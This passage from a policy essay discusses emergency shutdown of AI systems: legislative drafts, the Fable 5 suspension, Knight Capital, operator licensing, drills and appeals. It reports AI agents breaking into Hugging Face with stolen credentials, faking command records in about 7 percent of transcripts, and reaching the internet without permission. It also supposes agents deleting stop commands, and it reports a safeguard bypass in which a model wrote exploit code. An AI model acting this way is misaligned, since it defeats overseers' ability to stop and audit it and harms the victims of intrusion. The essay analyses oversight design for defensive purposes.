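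Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. The city disagreed and asked for emergency plans scaled to a company's fleet size and joint exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The city and Koopman have the better argument. Waymo's changes mainly deal with dark traffic lights, but the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could do the same on a larger scale, and the cars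 might be unable to reach a remote worker.

### What to establish before an emergency

Before anyone relies on a shutdown mechanism, the developer and its customers should find out who depends on the system. The developer's customer list won't include all of them. For example, a hospital may buy scheduling software from a company that pays another company for access to a model, and the hospital may not know which model it is. The House draft would require developers to notify users after an emergency order, but not to identify dependent services beforehand.

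Each of those services should also know how long it can run without the model. The best evidence is a trial in which it turns the model off for an hour at a quiet time, and then at a busy one. The result is useful only when compared with the likely length of a stop, because a hospital that can manage for four hours is ready for a brief pause but not a two-week one.

A backup needs its own test. An earlier version from the same developer won't help if it has the same fault or if the shutdown order covers everything the developer runs. Another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions, and it may not have enough capacity if thousands of customers switch to it at once. The hospital could test the backup on a full day's prescriptions for which pharmacists already know the right answers.

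Stopping a system can also destroy evidence. Cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may contain an agent's unfinished plan or passwords it has stolen. If there is time, staff should disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory before turning it off. The US House of Representatives' draft requires a company to preserve the model's weights and operating data "as soon as practicable" after an order, but does not say that this must happen before the shutdown. When an attack is doing serious damage, losing some evidence may do less harm than delaying the shutdown.

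Finally, the developer should know what a shutdown does to half-finished tasks, which the draft does not mention. Suppose an agent is moving 500 patients' appointments to a new calendar in batches of 100, and it deletes each batch from the old calendar before adding it to the new one. If the shutdown comes between the two steps, 100 patients lose their appointments. If the agent copied each batch before deleting it, the same shutdown would leave duplicates, which staff can easily remove.

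### The graduated measures in the House draft

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider five kinds of measures when writing rules on what companies must be able to do.

The mildest step is slowing the system, by limiting how fast the model produces output, how much access users have or how much computing power it gets. If an agent works at a tenth of its normal speed, a break-in that would have taken two hours takes 20 hours, and staff have much longer to respond. But slowing does not help if one more action would do the damage. It can also amount to a shutdown for some users. If a hospital's software times out after ten seconds, it can't use a model that takes 30 seconds to answer.

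Officials could instead disable or restrict a capability, such as running code or using the internet. This is often the best choice when the danger comes from one thing the model can do. The hospital's prescription checks could continue, though a programmer who needs the disabled capability would lose most of the model's value. The measure fails if the agent can do the same thing another way.

Suspending the system comes next. The draft does not explain how this differs from a shutdown, but a suspension is presumably temporary and leaves the system ready to resume.

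The draft lists moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version last, after a shutdown, although the move is usually less harmful. It makes a suspension or shutdown safer for those who depend on the model, so it should come first if there is time, but it does not stop the dangerous model by itself. A full shutdown is the most severe measure and makes sense when nobody can tell which part of the system is dangerous, or when the system has already evaded a milder measure.

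The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that such a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". This duty applies when the Secretary writes the rules, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, but not when the Secretary issues an order. An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the draft does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the order's effect on a hospital or a power grid. A court might read that requirement into the word "proportionate", but adding a clause would make it certain.

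Companies would have to be able to slow a system, restrict a capability or move dependent operations to a backup only if the Secretary's rules required it. The Secretary could probably still order one of these measures, because the list of actions an order "may include" is not exhaustive. But if the rules had not required companies to prepare for such measures, a company might only be able to turn everything off.

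### Choosing the least harmful step

Judges in the stun-belt cases expected trial courts to consider milder restraints first. A decision-maker facing a dangerous AI system could apply the same principle in four steps:

1. Name the danger, including who could suffer harm and how soon.
2. List the steps that would end the danger in time and that the company can actually carry out.
3. Choose the one that does the least harm to everyone affected.
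4. Record why each milder step would fail.

The second step is the hardest, because few measures are certain to work. The calculation that gave the threshold for a stop can be extended to several options. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm it would do, *c* the harm done by the chosen measure and *e* the probability that the measure works. Then

expected harm = *c* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × M

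Suppose the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. Disabling one capability costs $1 million and works 90 percent of the time. Suspending the system costs $5 million and works 99 percent of the time, and shutting it down costs $20 million and works 99.9 percent of the time. The table shows the expected harm in millions of dollars. (All the figures are invented.)

| Measure | If the danger would cost $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
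|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Disable one capability | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| Suspend the system | 5.2 | 7 | 25 |
| Shut it down | 20 | 20.2 | 22 |

As the danger grows, the best response changes from disabling a capability to suspending the system, and then to shutting it down. For the smallest danger, a shutdown is no better than doing nothing. These results depend heavily on how often each measure works, which is a good reason to test the smaller steps in drills as well as the full shutdown.

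### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by suspending the models for everyone.

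The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had done the assessment.

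The public evidence for suspending Fable 5 is thin. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter and had offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier to check.

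The government's side described a much graver danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the version given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying technique that led to a harmful result. Without the department's evaluation, an outsider cannot settle this dispute. The letter itself gives some reason for doubt, because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

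The controls lasted 18 days, until June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could use an earlier one. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the controls began, too short for most organisations to build much around it.

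Some customers still said the shutdown had hurt them badly. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company, sued the government on June 23. Its complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). These are a plaintiff's allegations, and a court would want to know why an older model was not an adequate substitute. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) repeats a remark by British lawmakers that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline, but she gives no example of harm to a patient.

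Maldonado argues that smaller steps were available. The government could have told Anthropic about the flaw confidentially and set a deadline for fixing it, with extra safeguards on exploit code in the meantime. She takes the settlement as proof, because it restored Mythos 5 for only about 100 vetted institutions. She is right about restricted access, which required little more than a list of names and could probably have begun on June 12. The settlement is weaker evidence that a technical fix was available, because Anthropic had to train a new classifier that did not exist when the order arrived. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Until it was ready, a cruder measure might have been enough, such as sending every security-related request to the older Opus 4.8, where blocked requests now go.

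If Sacks's account is correct, the government tried a smaller step first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A refusal would show that a request was not enough, but not that a narrower compulsory order would also have failed.

The suspension may not have removed the danger either. If eight other models could write the same code, an attacker could use one of them. Maldonado would therefore require officials to show that a capability is not already available elsewhere before restricting a model. That goes a little too far, because a new model could make a known kind of attack much cheaper or faster. Anthropic's proposed scoring system for such flaws handles this better. It rates a flaw by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds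 of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take and how easily others could find the technique. Officials could use the same four criteria to specify the danger before choosing a remedy.

### When there is no time for small steps

Trying milder measures one after another can waste time. If staff spend ten minutes on each of four measures before shutting a system down, an attacker gains 40 minutes.

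Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the problem. A narrow way around a model's safeguards would call for a repair and monitoring. A model that gave attackers moderate help would call for narrower access and more detailed logs. A high-risk capability with weak safeguards would call for temporary restrictions, and an acute threat to national security would call for an emergency order. A new agency would review urgent threats within 72 hours and then order a temporary remedy. Rasser thinks this is feasible because the agency would only check a specific claim against tests it had run before the model's release.

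That timetable would have suited the Fable 5 dispute, which took more than two weeks to settle, but it is too slow for an attack already under way. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, so a 72-hour review that began with the first intrusion would have ended after the attack was over.

Companies can avoid most of the delay by choosing the steps in advance. Under such a plan, staff might withdraw all of an agent's credentials at once if it uses a stolen password, and cut the power to its machines if it interferes with that. Staff can then go straight to a severe measure when the event warrants it, instead of working up from the mildest. The House draft would allow this, because it calls for measures that fit the severity and immediacy of the risk. Anthropic has similarly promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms that a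 flaw in its safeguards is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid.

Staff can also start with a broad stop and restore the harmless parts as they learn more. This works well for a research run or a chatbot, where being offline for a few minutes does little harm. It is a bad plan for a hospital without a tested backup, and a worse one for cars in traffic.

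A step chosen in advance can become outdated, however. Waymo introduced its remote confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller blackouts. By December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for them, and they left cars standing at intersections. A plan for stopping an AI system needs to be tested again whenever the number of people who depend on the system has grown substantially.

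## What operators must know and be allowed to do

The operators on duty need enough knowledge of an AI system to recognise a real danger, enough practice with the shutdown mechanism to use it under pressure, and permission to use it. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, an engineer who helped build the model may never have sent a stop command, and a night-shift technician who has practised sending one fifty times may believe that only a vice-president can order it.

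### What would count as proof

A written examination can test whether operators know which programs keep running after each kind of stop, for example, or whether they can sort alarms from past incidents into true and false. But passing it doesn't show that they can find the right command quickly in the middle of the night.

Timed drills are better evidence of skill. The clock should run from the alarm until someone else confirms that the system has stopped. Some alarms must be false, because otherwise an operator who immediately stops the system at every alarm would get a perfect score. Testers should report both the share of real dangers the operator stopped in time and the share of false alarms the operator correctly dismissed.

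A few drills give only a rough estimate of one operator's reliability. An operator who stops nine out of ten simulated dangers might have a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. If 12 operators of similar ability stop 108 out of 120, the range for the team is about 83 to 95 percent. Drills are also unrealistic if half the alarms are real, since nearly all alarms in ordinary work may be false. Unannounced drills during normal shifts are closer to a real emergency.

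The authority to stop a system should be in writing. The document can name who may order each kind of stop, for how long, whose approval they don't need, and who takes over if they are away. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that its rules were not clear enough in July.

Staff may have clear written authority to stop a system and still not dare to use it. What happened to people who stopped something by mistake is better evidence. A company could show that its staff made six false stops last year and that none of them lost a bonus or a promotion as a result. If it has no false stops on record, its alarms may be excellent, or its staff may be afraid. A drill in which a senior manager phones the operator halfway through and asks for ten more minutes can help to tell which.

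### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial.

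The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold, so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

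In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the program's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems sent staff automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the stock market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage.

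When the market opened, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders without keeping count. Senior staff quickly noticed a large volume of shares building up in an account for unmatched trades, but they couldn't tell where the shares were coming from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and did not display the limits Knight had set for its accounts. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

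The technology team tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function was still on those servers, so those servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had resulted in more than four million trades. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

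Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, because undoing an update often helps when a program fails just after it. If the staff had known that Power Peg was still on the servers, they would probably have guessed differently, so the mistake was partly due to a lack of knowledge. But they could also have disconnected the program from the market before looking for the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, and said that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

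The order does not describe anyone who wanted to disconnect but lacked permission, so Knight is strong evidence that staff need knowledge and a rule for stopping, and weaker evidence about authority. Under an equivalent rule for AI emergencies, staff would stop an agent before repairing it whenever they cannot explain what it is doing and the harm is growing.

Knight also shows the limits of a signed certificate. Five months before the loss, its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule on market controls. The SEC objected that having processes does not mean the controls are adequate. In its own review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned.

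### How the United States licenses reactor operators

The judges in the stun-belt cases did not set a syllabus or a pass mark for the officers with the transmitter. The US rules for people who work the controls of nuclear reactors are much more detailed. They appear in *Operators' Licenses* (1987) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The version described here was current to July 2026.

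Reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Before applying, they must carry out at least five significant control operations on the reactor or on a simulator that reproduces its control room. They then take a written examination that samples 14 subjects, including reactor theory, the ways safety systems can fail, and emergency procedures.

The operating test takes place partly on a walk through the plant and partly on a simulator, or on the plant itself if the NRC approves. It samples 13 abilities, such as responding to warning signals and working as part of the control-room team. If the operator's job includes deciding whether to put the emergency plan into effect, the test can also cover that responsibility. Applicants may therefore have to show that they understand what the job authorises them to do, as well as how to work the controls.

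A nuclear plant may write its own operator examination questions, with the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But in 1998 the NRC decided to keep conducting and grading the simulator and walk-through tests itself, which it considered the part of the process that depends most on performance (NRC, 1998). AI regulators could divide the work in the same way, with developers writing the exam questions and an outside examiner watching the drills.

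Passing once is not enough. According to the eCFR, operators must also meet these conditions:

- a new operating test every year, and a written examination as part of a training programme that lasts no more than two years
- at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter
- 40 hours of supervised work before returning to the controls, if they have missed that minimum
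- a medical examination every two years
- a new licence after six years, or if they leave the company that runs the plant

Each licence covers only the plant for which the NRC issued it. This is sensible because someone who can run one reactor safely may misread the controls of another. An AI company would find the rule hard to copy, because its software changes more often than a reactor's control room and operators could not retake a full examination after every update. The company could instead explain each change to everyone on duty and run a short drill after any update that alters how the stop command works.

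Full licensing would be excessive for many AI systems. Even the nuclear rules are lighter for research and other non-power reactors, whose operators need only four hours in the role each quarter, compared with at least 56 at a power plant. A small firm that runs a translation model might need only a written instruction and a yearly drill. Staff who can stop a model capable of breaking into computer networks should probably face an outside examiner. The nuclear rules don't show how much each requirement reduces accidents, so a regulator who copied them would be relying partly on judgment.

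### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

European law sets only general rules on operators' knowledge, their authority and the stop control. The rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. All these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

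The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. That duty should make it easier for a nervous employee to stop the system, because the employer may break the law by continuing to use it. But neither article expressly protects an employee who stops the system by mistake.

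These duties do not apply yet. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Even then, they would probably not cover an internal test like OpenAI's in July, because they concern systems that a provider supplies for use.

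Neither article requires an examination or a minimum number of practice hours, or sets a time limit for stopping the system. A deployer could do very little and still meet the wording on authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart proves adequate oversight. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever used the stop button.

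Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the responsibility for reducing automation bias as unevenly split between providers and deployers. Article 14 names the bias and places the duty on the provider, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. The provider might put a warning in the manual, and the deployer might never check whether its staff are approving everything they see. The deployer is better placed to run that check because it sets the workload and can watch its staff at work.

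### The exercises in NC12

Sobel's British amendment NC12 would have required ministers' regulations to set rules for data-centre operators on secure channels for receiving a shutdown order and on regular emergency exercises. The exercises were meant to ensure that operators could receive an order safely and carry it out.

This goes further than the European articles, which do not expressly require a drill. However, the clause did not say how often to hold exercises or what would count as failure, so the regulations would have had to settle both. It also placed the duty on the data centres and did not require ministers or their officials to take part. An exercise that starts when the order arrives cannot show whether the government would have decided in time. A joint exercise could start earlier, for example with an ambiguous report that comes in at a weekend while the minister is on a plane.

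Exercises carry some risk. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight used test data in a weekend rehearsal of its disaster plan. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks quoted prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. Anyone who runs a shutdown drill on live equipment should have a second person confirm afterwards that every setting is back to normal.

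### When people stop paying attention

Automation bias and alarm fatigue can both cause trained operators to miss a danger. In alarm fatigue, people who have dealt with many false alarms begin to dismiss new ones without looking properly. Knight's emails are a poor example of alarm fatigue, despite the resemblance, because Knight never told its staff to treat them as alarms.

In the most relevant experiment so far, Anthropic's comparison of people with an automatic classifier, most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If operators at a shutdown desk did as badly, their approval would provide almost no protection. They may well do better, since they would be trained and would know that their job was to look for danger.

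The refusal rate alone does not explain why so many testers approved the command. Some may have trusted the agent, some may have stopped reading after a run of harmless requests, and others may not have understood the command. These causes need different remedies. Researchers could measure fatigue by showing the dangerous command to one group after five harmless requests and to another after 100. They could measure automation bias by showing the same command to two more groups and telling only one that an automatic check had approved it. They could measure knowledge by asking everyone afterwards what the command would do.

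A company can measure how often its staff catch dangerous requests by inserting harmless imitations into their ordinary work. If each reviewer sees one a day for 250 working days, the company will know that person's detection rate to within about six percentage points. That rate is much better evidence than a certificate from a course on automation bias, because someone can understand the bias and still approve the two-hundredth request of the day without reading it.

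### One person or two

A company that fears mistaken shutdowns may want two people to approve each one. Suppose that an operator wrongly stops the system in 10 percent of false alarms, and wrongly lets it continue in 10 percent of real ones. The table shows what happens if a second person has to agree. (The figures are invented.)

| Who must agree | False alarms that lead to a stop | Real dangers that continue |
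|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10% | 10% |
| Two, each judging independently | 1% | 19% |
| Two, but the second approves half of all stop orders unread | 5.5% | 14.5% |

Requiring two careful operators to approve a shutdown prevents most false stops but lets nearly twice as many real dangers continue as requiring only one. If the second operator often signs without reading, the company loses much of the protection against false stops and still misses more real dangers than it would with one operator.

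Finding a second person also takes time. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute search for an approver might have cost it roughly $50 million, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. A second person would have been far more useful a few days earlier. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Two-person approval is best suited to decisions that can wait, such as changing the shutdown mechanism.

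The EU's AI Act has a similar two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 does not require a second person to approve the use of the stop button.

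One trained operator could have authority to pause an AI agent or a research run at once, with a second person reviewing the decision within the hour. Even a brief mistaken shutdown of a model that hospitals use may injure someone. Two approvals make more sense for such a model, provided that several people are always available to give the second one and that a single operator may act if none of them answers within, say, two minutes.

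### People and automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown protects against operators who are slow, distracted or afraid, but it lacks the protection a human decision gives against a faulty alarm or a trigger that doesn't suit the situation. Knight chose human monitoring for its order program, although it had automatic stops for some other trading strategies.

The account where the unwanted shares built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, too fast for any human operator to react. But an automatic stop at such a low limit might have interrupted trading on ordinary days, because the account also held other trades. Knight would have had to test the limit against its past trading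 before relying on it.

The US securities market-access rule required Knight Capital to have controls designed to block orders that exceeded preset limits, and the SEC concluded that a tool relying on people to watch a screen was not enough. Regulators could impose a similar requirement on AI developers where a dangerous event is easy to define and happens too fast for people to respond.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is developing an automatic shutdown, but not what would trigger it or whether a person could intervene. If an agent deletes a stop command, software should probably end that agent's work without waiting for human approval. Where the evidence is harder to judge, as with concealed intentions, an automatic pause of a few minutes, followed by a human decision, would limit the damage from either stopping an agent needlessly or letting a harmful one continue.

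Operators still need training when shutdown is automated, because they must take over if the automation fails. Under the nuclear rules in the eCFR, reactor operators practise responding to a failed automatic control system and to control rods that will not move, where these apply to their plant, during each two-year training cycle. An AI company could similarly disable its automatic shutdown during a drill, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to notice and stop the AI system themselves.

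## Records, appeal and restart after a shutdown

A long shutdown needs stronger proof than a short one, so someone who orders a shutdown on evidence gathered in half an hour should finish proving the case afterwards. A thorough inquiry is useful even if the alarm was false, because it gives the developer another real case for measuring its monitor's errors.

### What to record

An inquiry needs at least five records:

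- the alarm, with the data that set it off
- the decision, with the name of the person who made it and the reasons
- the time at which someone sent the command
- the time at which each part of the system stopped
- the effects on users, including those who reach the system through another company

Recording the time of each step in a shutdown shows where a delay arose. Suppose an alarm sounds at 2:00 a.m. An engineer opens it at 2:25 and sends the shutdown command at 2:30. Every machine but one stops by 2:31, and the last stops at 3:10. A report that gave only the total of 70 minutes would not show that nobody opened the alarm for 25 minutes, or that one machine kept running for 40 minutes after the command.

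Operators should record their reasons for a shutdown when they make the decision. An operator can be right to stop a system that later proves harmless, but without a record of what the operator knew at the time, reviewers will tend to judge the decision by what they learned afterwards. New evidence of danger can justify a new order but, on the approach in Mar's case, cannot justify the original one.

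The system under suspicion must not be able to alter the records. METR, a non-profit, evaluated transcripts of the July agents' work. About 7 percent of them contained faked records of commands, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), although METR considered the faking small-scale. A separate machine should log commands and network traffic as they happen, and the agents should have no credentials for it.

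### What the House draft and NC12 would catch

The US House of Representatives' draft would save some of this evidence. A company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system runs. Telemetry should show what the agents did and when each machine stopped, but not why an official issued the order. The duty begins only with the order, so a company that routinely deletes logs after 14 days might already have lost the records from the start of the incident.

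The company must then confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. This check could find a forgotten copy of a model, like the one OpenAI overlooked until July 29, but not a mistake in the order itself. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the determination behind the order and the actions the company had to take. The draft sets no deadline for this report and does not require it to cover the effects on users.

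A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the June order to Anthropic had come under this law, the company would have had from 5:21 p.m. on a Friday until the same time on Sunday to ask. The Secretary could then have refused by not replying until the following Friday. This procedure could quickly correct a simple error, such as an order that names the wrong model. It is a poor check on bias because the official who made the decision also reviews it.

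The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. It does not have to wait for the Secretary's answer, and the court could probably suspend the order in the meantime, but the draft sets no date for a ruling. The draft also does not require the Secretary to reconsider if evidence of an error emerges after both deadlines have passed. This could happen if, for example, a forensic study showed after 90 days that a disk fault, rather than an agent, had deleted a shutdown command.

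Sobel's NC12 relied more on publicity. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. A week is soon enough to expose an order with no plausible reason. Members of Parliament would be less likely to spot a subtle technical error, and the clause gave them no power to cancel the order.

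Under the clause, the High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled requirements and ordered compensation, but only where officials had used their enforcement powers. The clause did not mention an appeal against the original shutdown order. A company could presumably have sought ordinary judicial review of that order, but British courts seldom award damages in such cases.

| Mistake | House draft | NC12 |
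|---|---|---|
| Part of the system keeps running | Audit after the company confirms the stop, with no deadline | No express check |
| The order rests on a false fact | The Secretary may correct it within about a week, or a court later | Parliament sees the reasons within seven days |
| The order is too broad | Same as for a false fact | The High Court can narrow enforcement action, with no deadline |
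| The order outlasts the danger | No clause ends it | No clause ends it, though the High Court can cancel enforcement action |
| A false stop costs the operator money | No compensation | Possible compensation after enforcement action |

### Evidence that the government keeps secret

An appeal is of little use to a company that does not know what evidence it has to answer. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace where the US Navy trained. In July the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September the President ordered it to sell the four companies, and neither he nor CFIUS showed it any evidence.

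In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Henderson (2014) held that courts could review the procedure behind the President's decision, even though the law barred them from reviewing the decision itself. A company that stands to lose property must at least learn of the official action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. Ralls was entitled to these protections even though it might have lost anyway. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence or the President's thinking on sensitive questions.

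The same court would hear appeals under the House draft, but the draft does not itself give a company any right to see the Secretary's evidence. A developer's contracts with its customers would probably count as property, as Ralls's contracts with a local electricity company did. But Ralls was entitled to respond before the President's final order, so the case does not settle how soon officials must disclose their evidence after an emergency shutdown.

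Some of the evidence for a shutdown may well be secret, since the Secretary must consult the Director of National Intelligence. If all of it is secret, the company has nothing in the ruling to rebut. Legislators could prevent that by requiring every order to cite at least one unclassified fact, such as a log entry or a test result that others can reproduce.

The evidence can also arrive late. The government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents on November 21, 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. That was almost 26 months after the President's order, a delay in which an AI company could lose most of its customers. Mondaq's article of the same title adds that the lawsuit had not changed the decision to make Ralls sell.

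CFIUS's own order lasted only 57 days, and courts normally decline to rule on an order that has ended. Judge Henderson made an exception because such orders typically end before a lawsuit can finish and Ralls might well face another. By the same reasoning, a court could review an 18-day shutdown of a model after the model was back in service. The ruling would come too late to affect that shutdown but would restrain officials in later ones.

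### Evidence that the company keeps to itself

Companies can also withhold evidence. On August 10, 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI about the July incident, including its logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company provided some of the logs on August 31. Casar (2026) replied that OpenAI had failed to release the logs and had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or what happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

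OpenAI referred him to the outside review by METR and Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment. They were not protecting OpenAI, since their findings made the incident look much larger than the company's first account had. But they could investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they did not see everything the models had written. MeriTalk reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an inquiry in September, complained that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity.

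The company may have had good reasons for caution. Logs of a break-in can contain passwords, working attack methods and the victim's data. The members of Congress had sent a letter, which lacks the legal force of a subpoena. These are reasons to limit who reads the logs, but a court or regulator could still examine them in private.

A company that appeals a shutdown has an incentive to submit only the logs that help it. Anthropic assured Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented three incidents involving its models. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. An appeal clause could require a company to submit complete logs for a fixed period before and after the alarm.

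The House draft exempts any non-public information that companies submit to the Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption keeps passwords and attack methods away from criminals, but it could also prevent a hospital from finding out why its service stopped. The department could publish a summary without the dangerous details.

### Political misuse and fear of review

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration when the June order arrived. In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term officials generally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, and a federal judge paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

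Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order was political. Amazon's report had given officials another reason to act, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" before the Commerce Department suspended a model, according to CFO Dive. Written reasons would help reviewers compare cases. If several companies' models had the same flaw and officials stopped only one, the officials would have to explain the difference.

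A report to legislators is weak protection when the president's or prime minister's party controls the legislature. Courts are more independent, but strict review could make an honest official hesitate while an attack continues. The size of this effect probably depends on what happens to officials who turn out to be wrong. Chicago's food inspectors could be sued personally, which gave them a strong reason to wait. Even a thorough review should cause little delay if the state pays any compensation, the order stays in force during the review, and the court judges the decision by what the official knew at the time.

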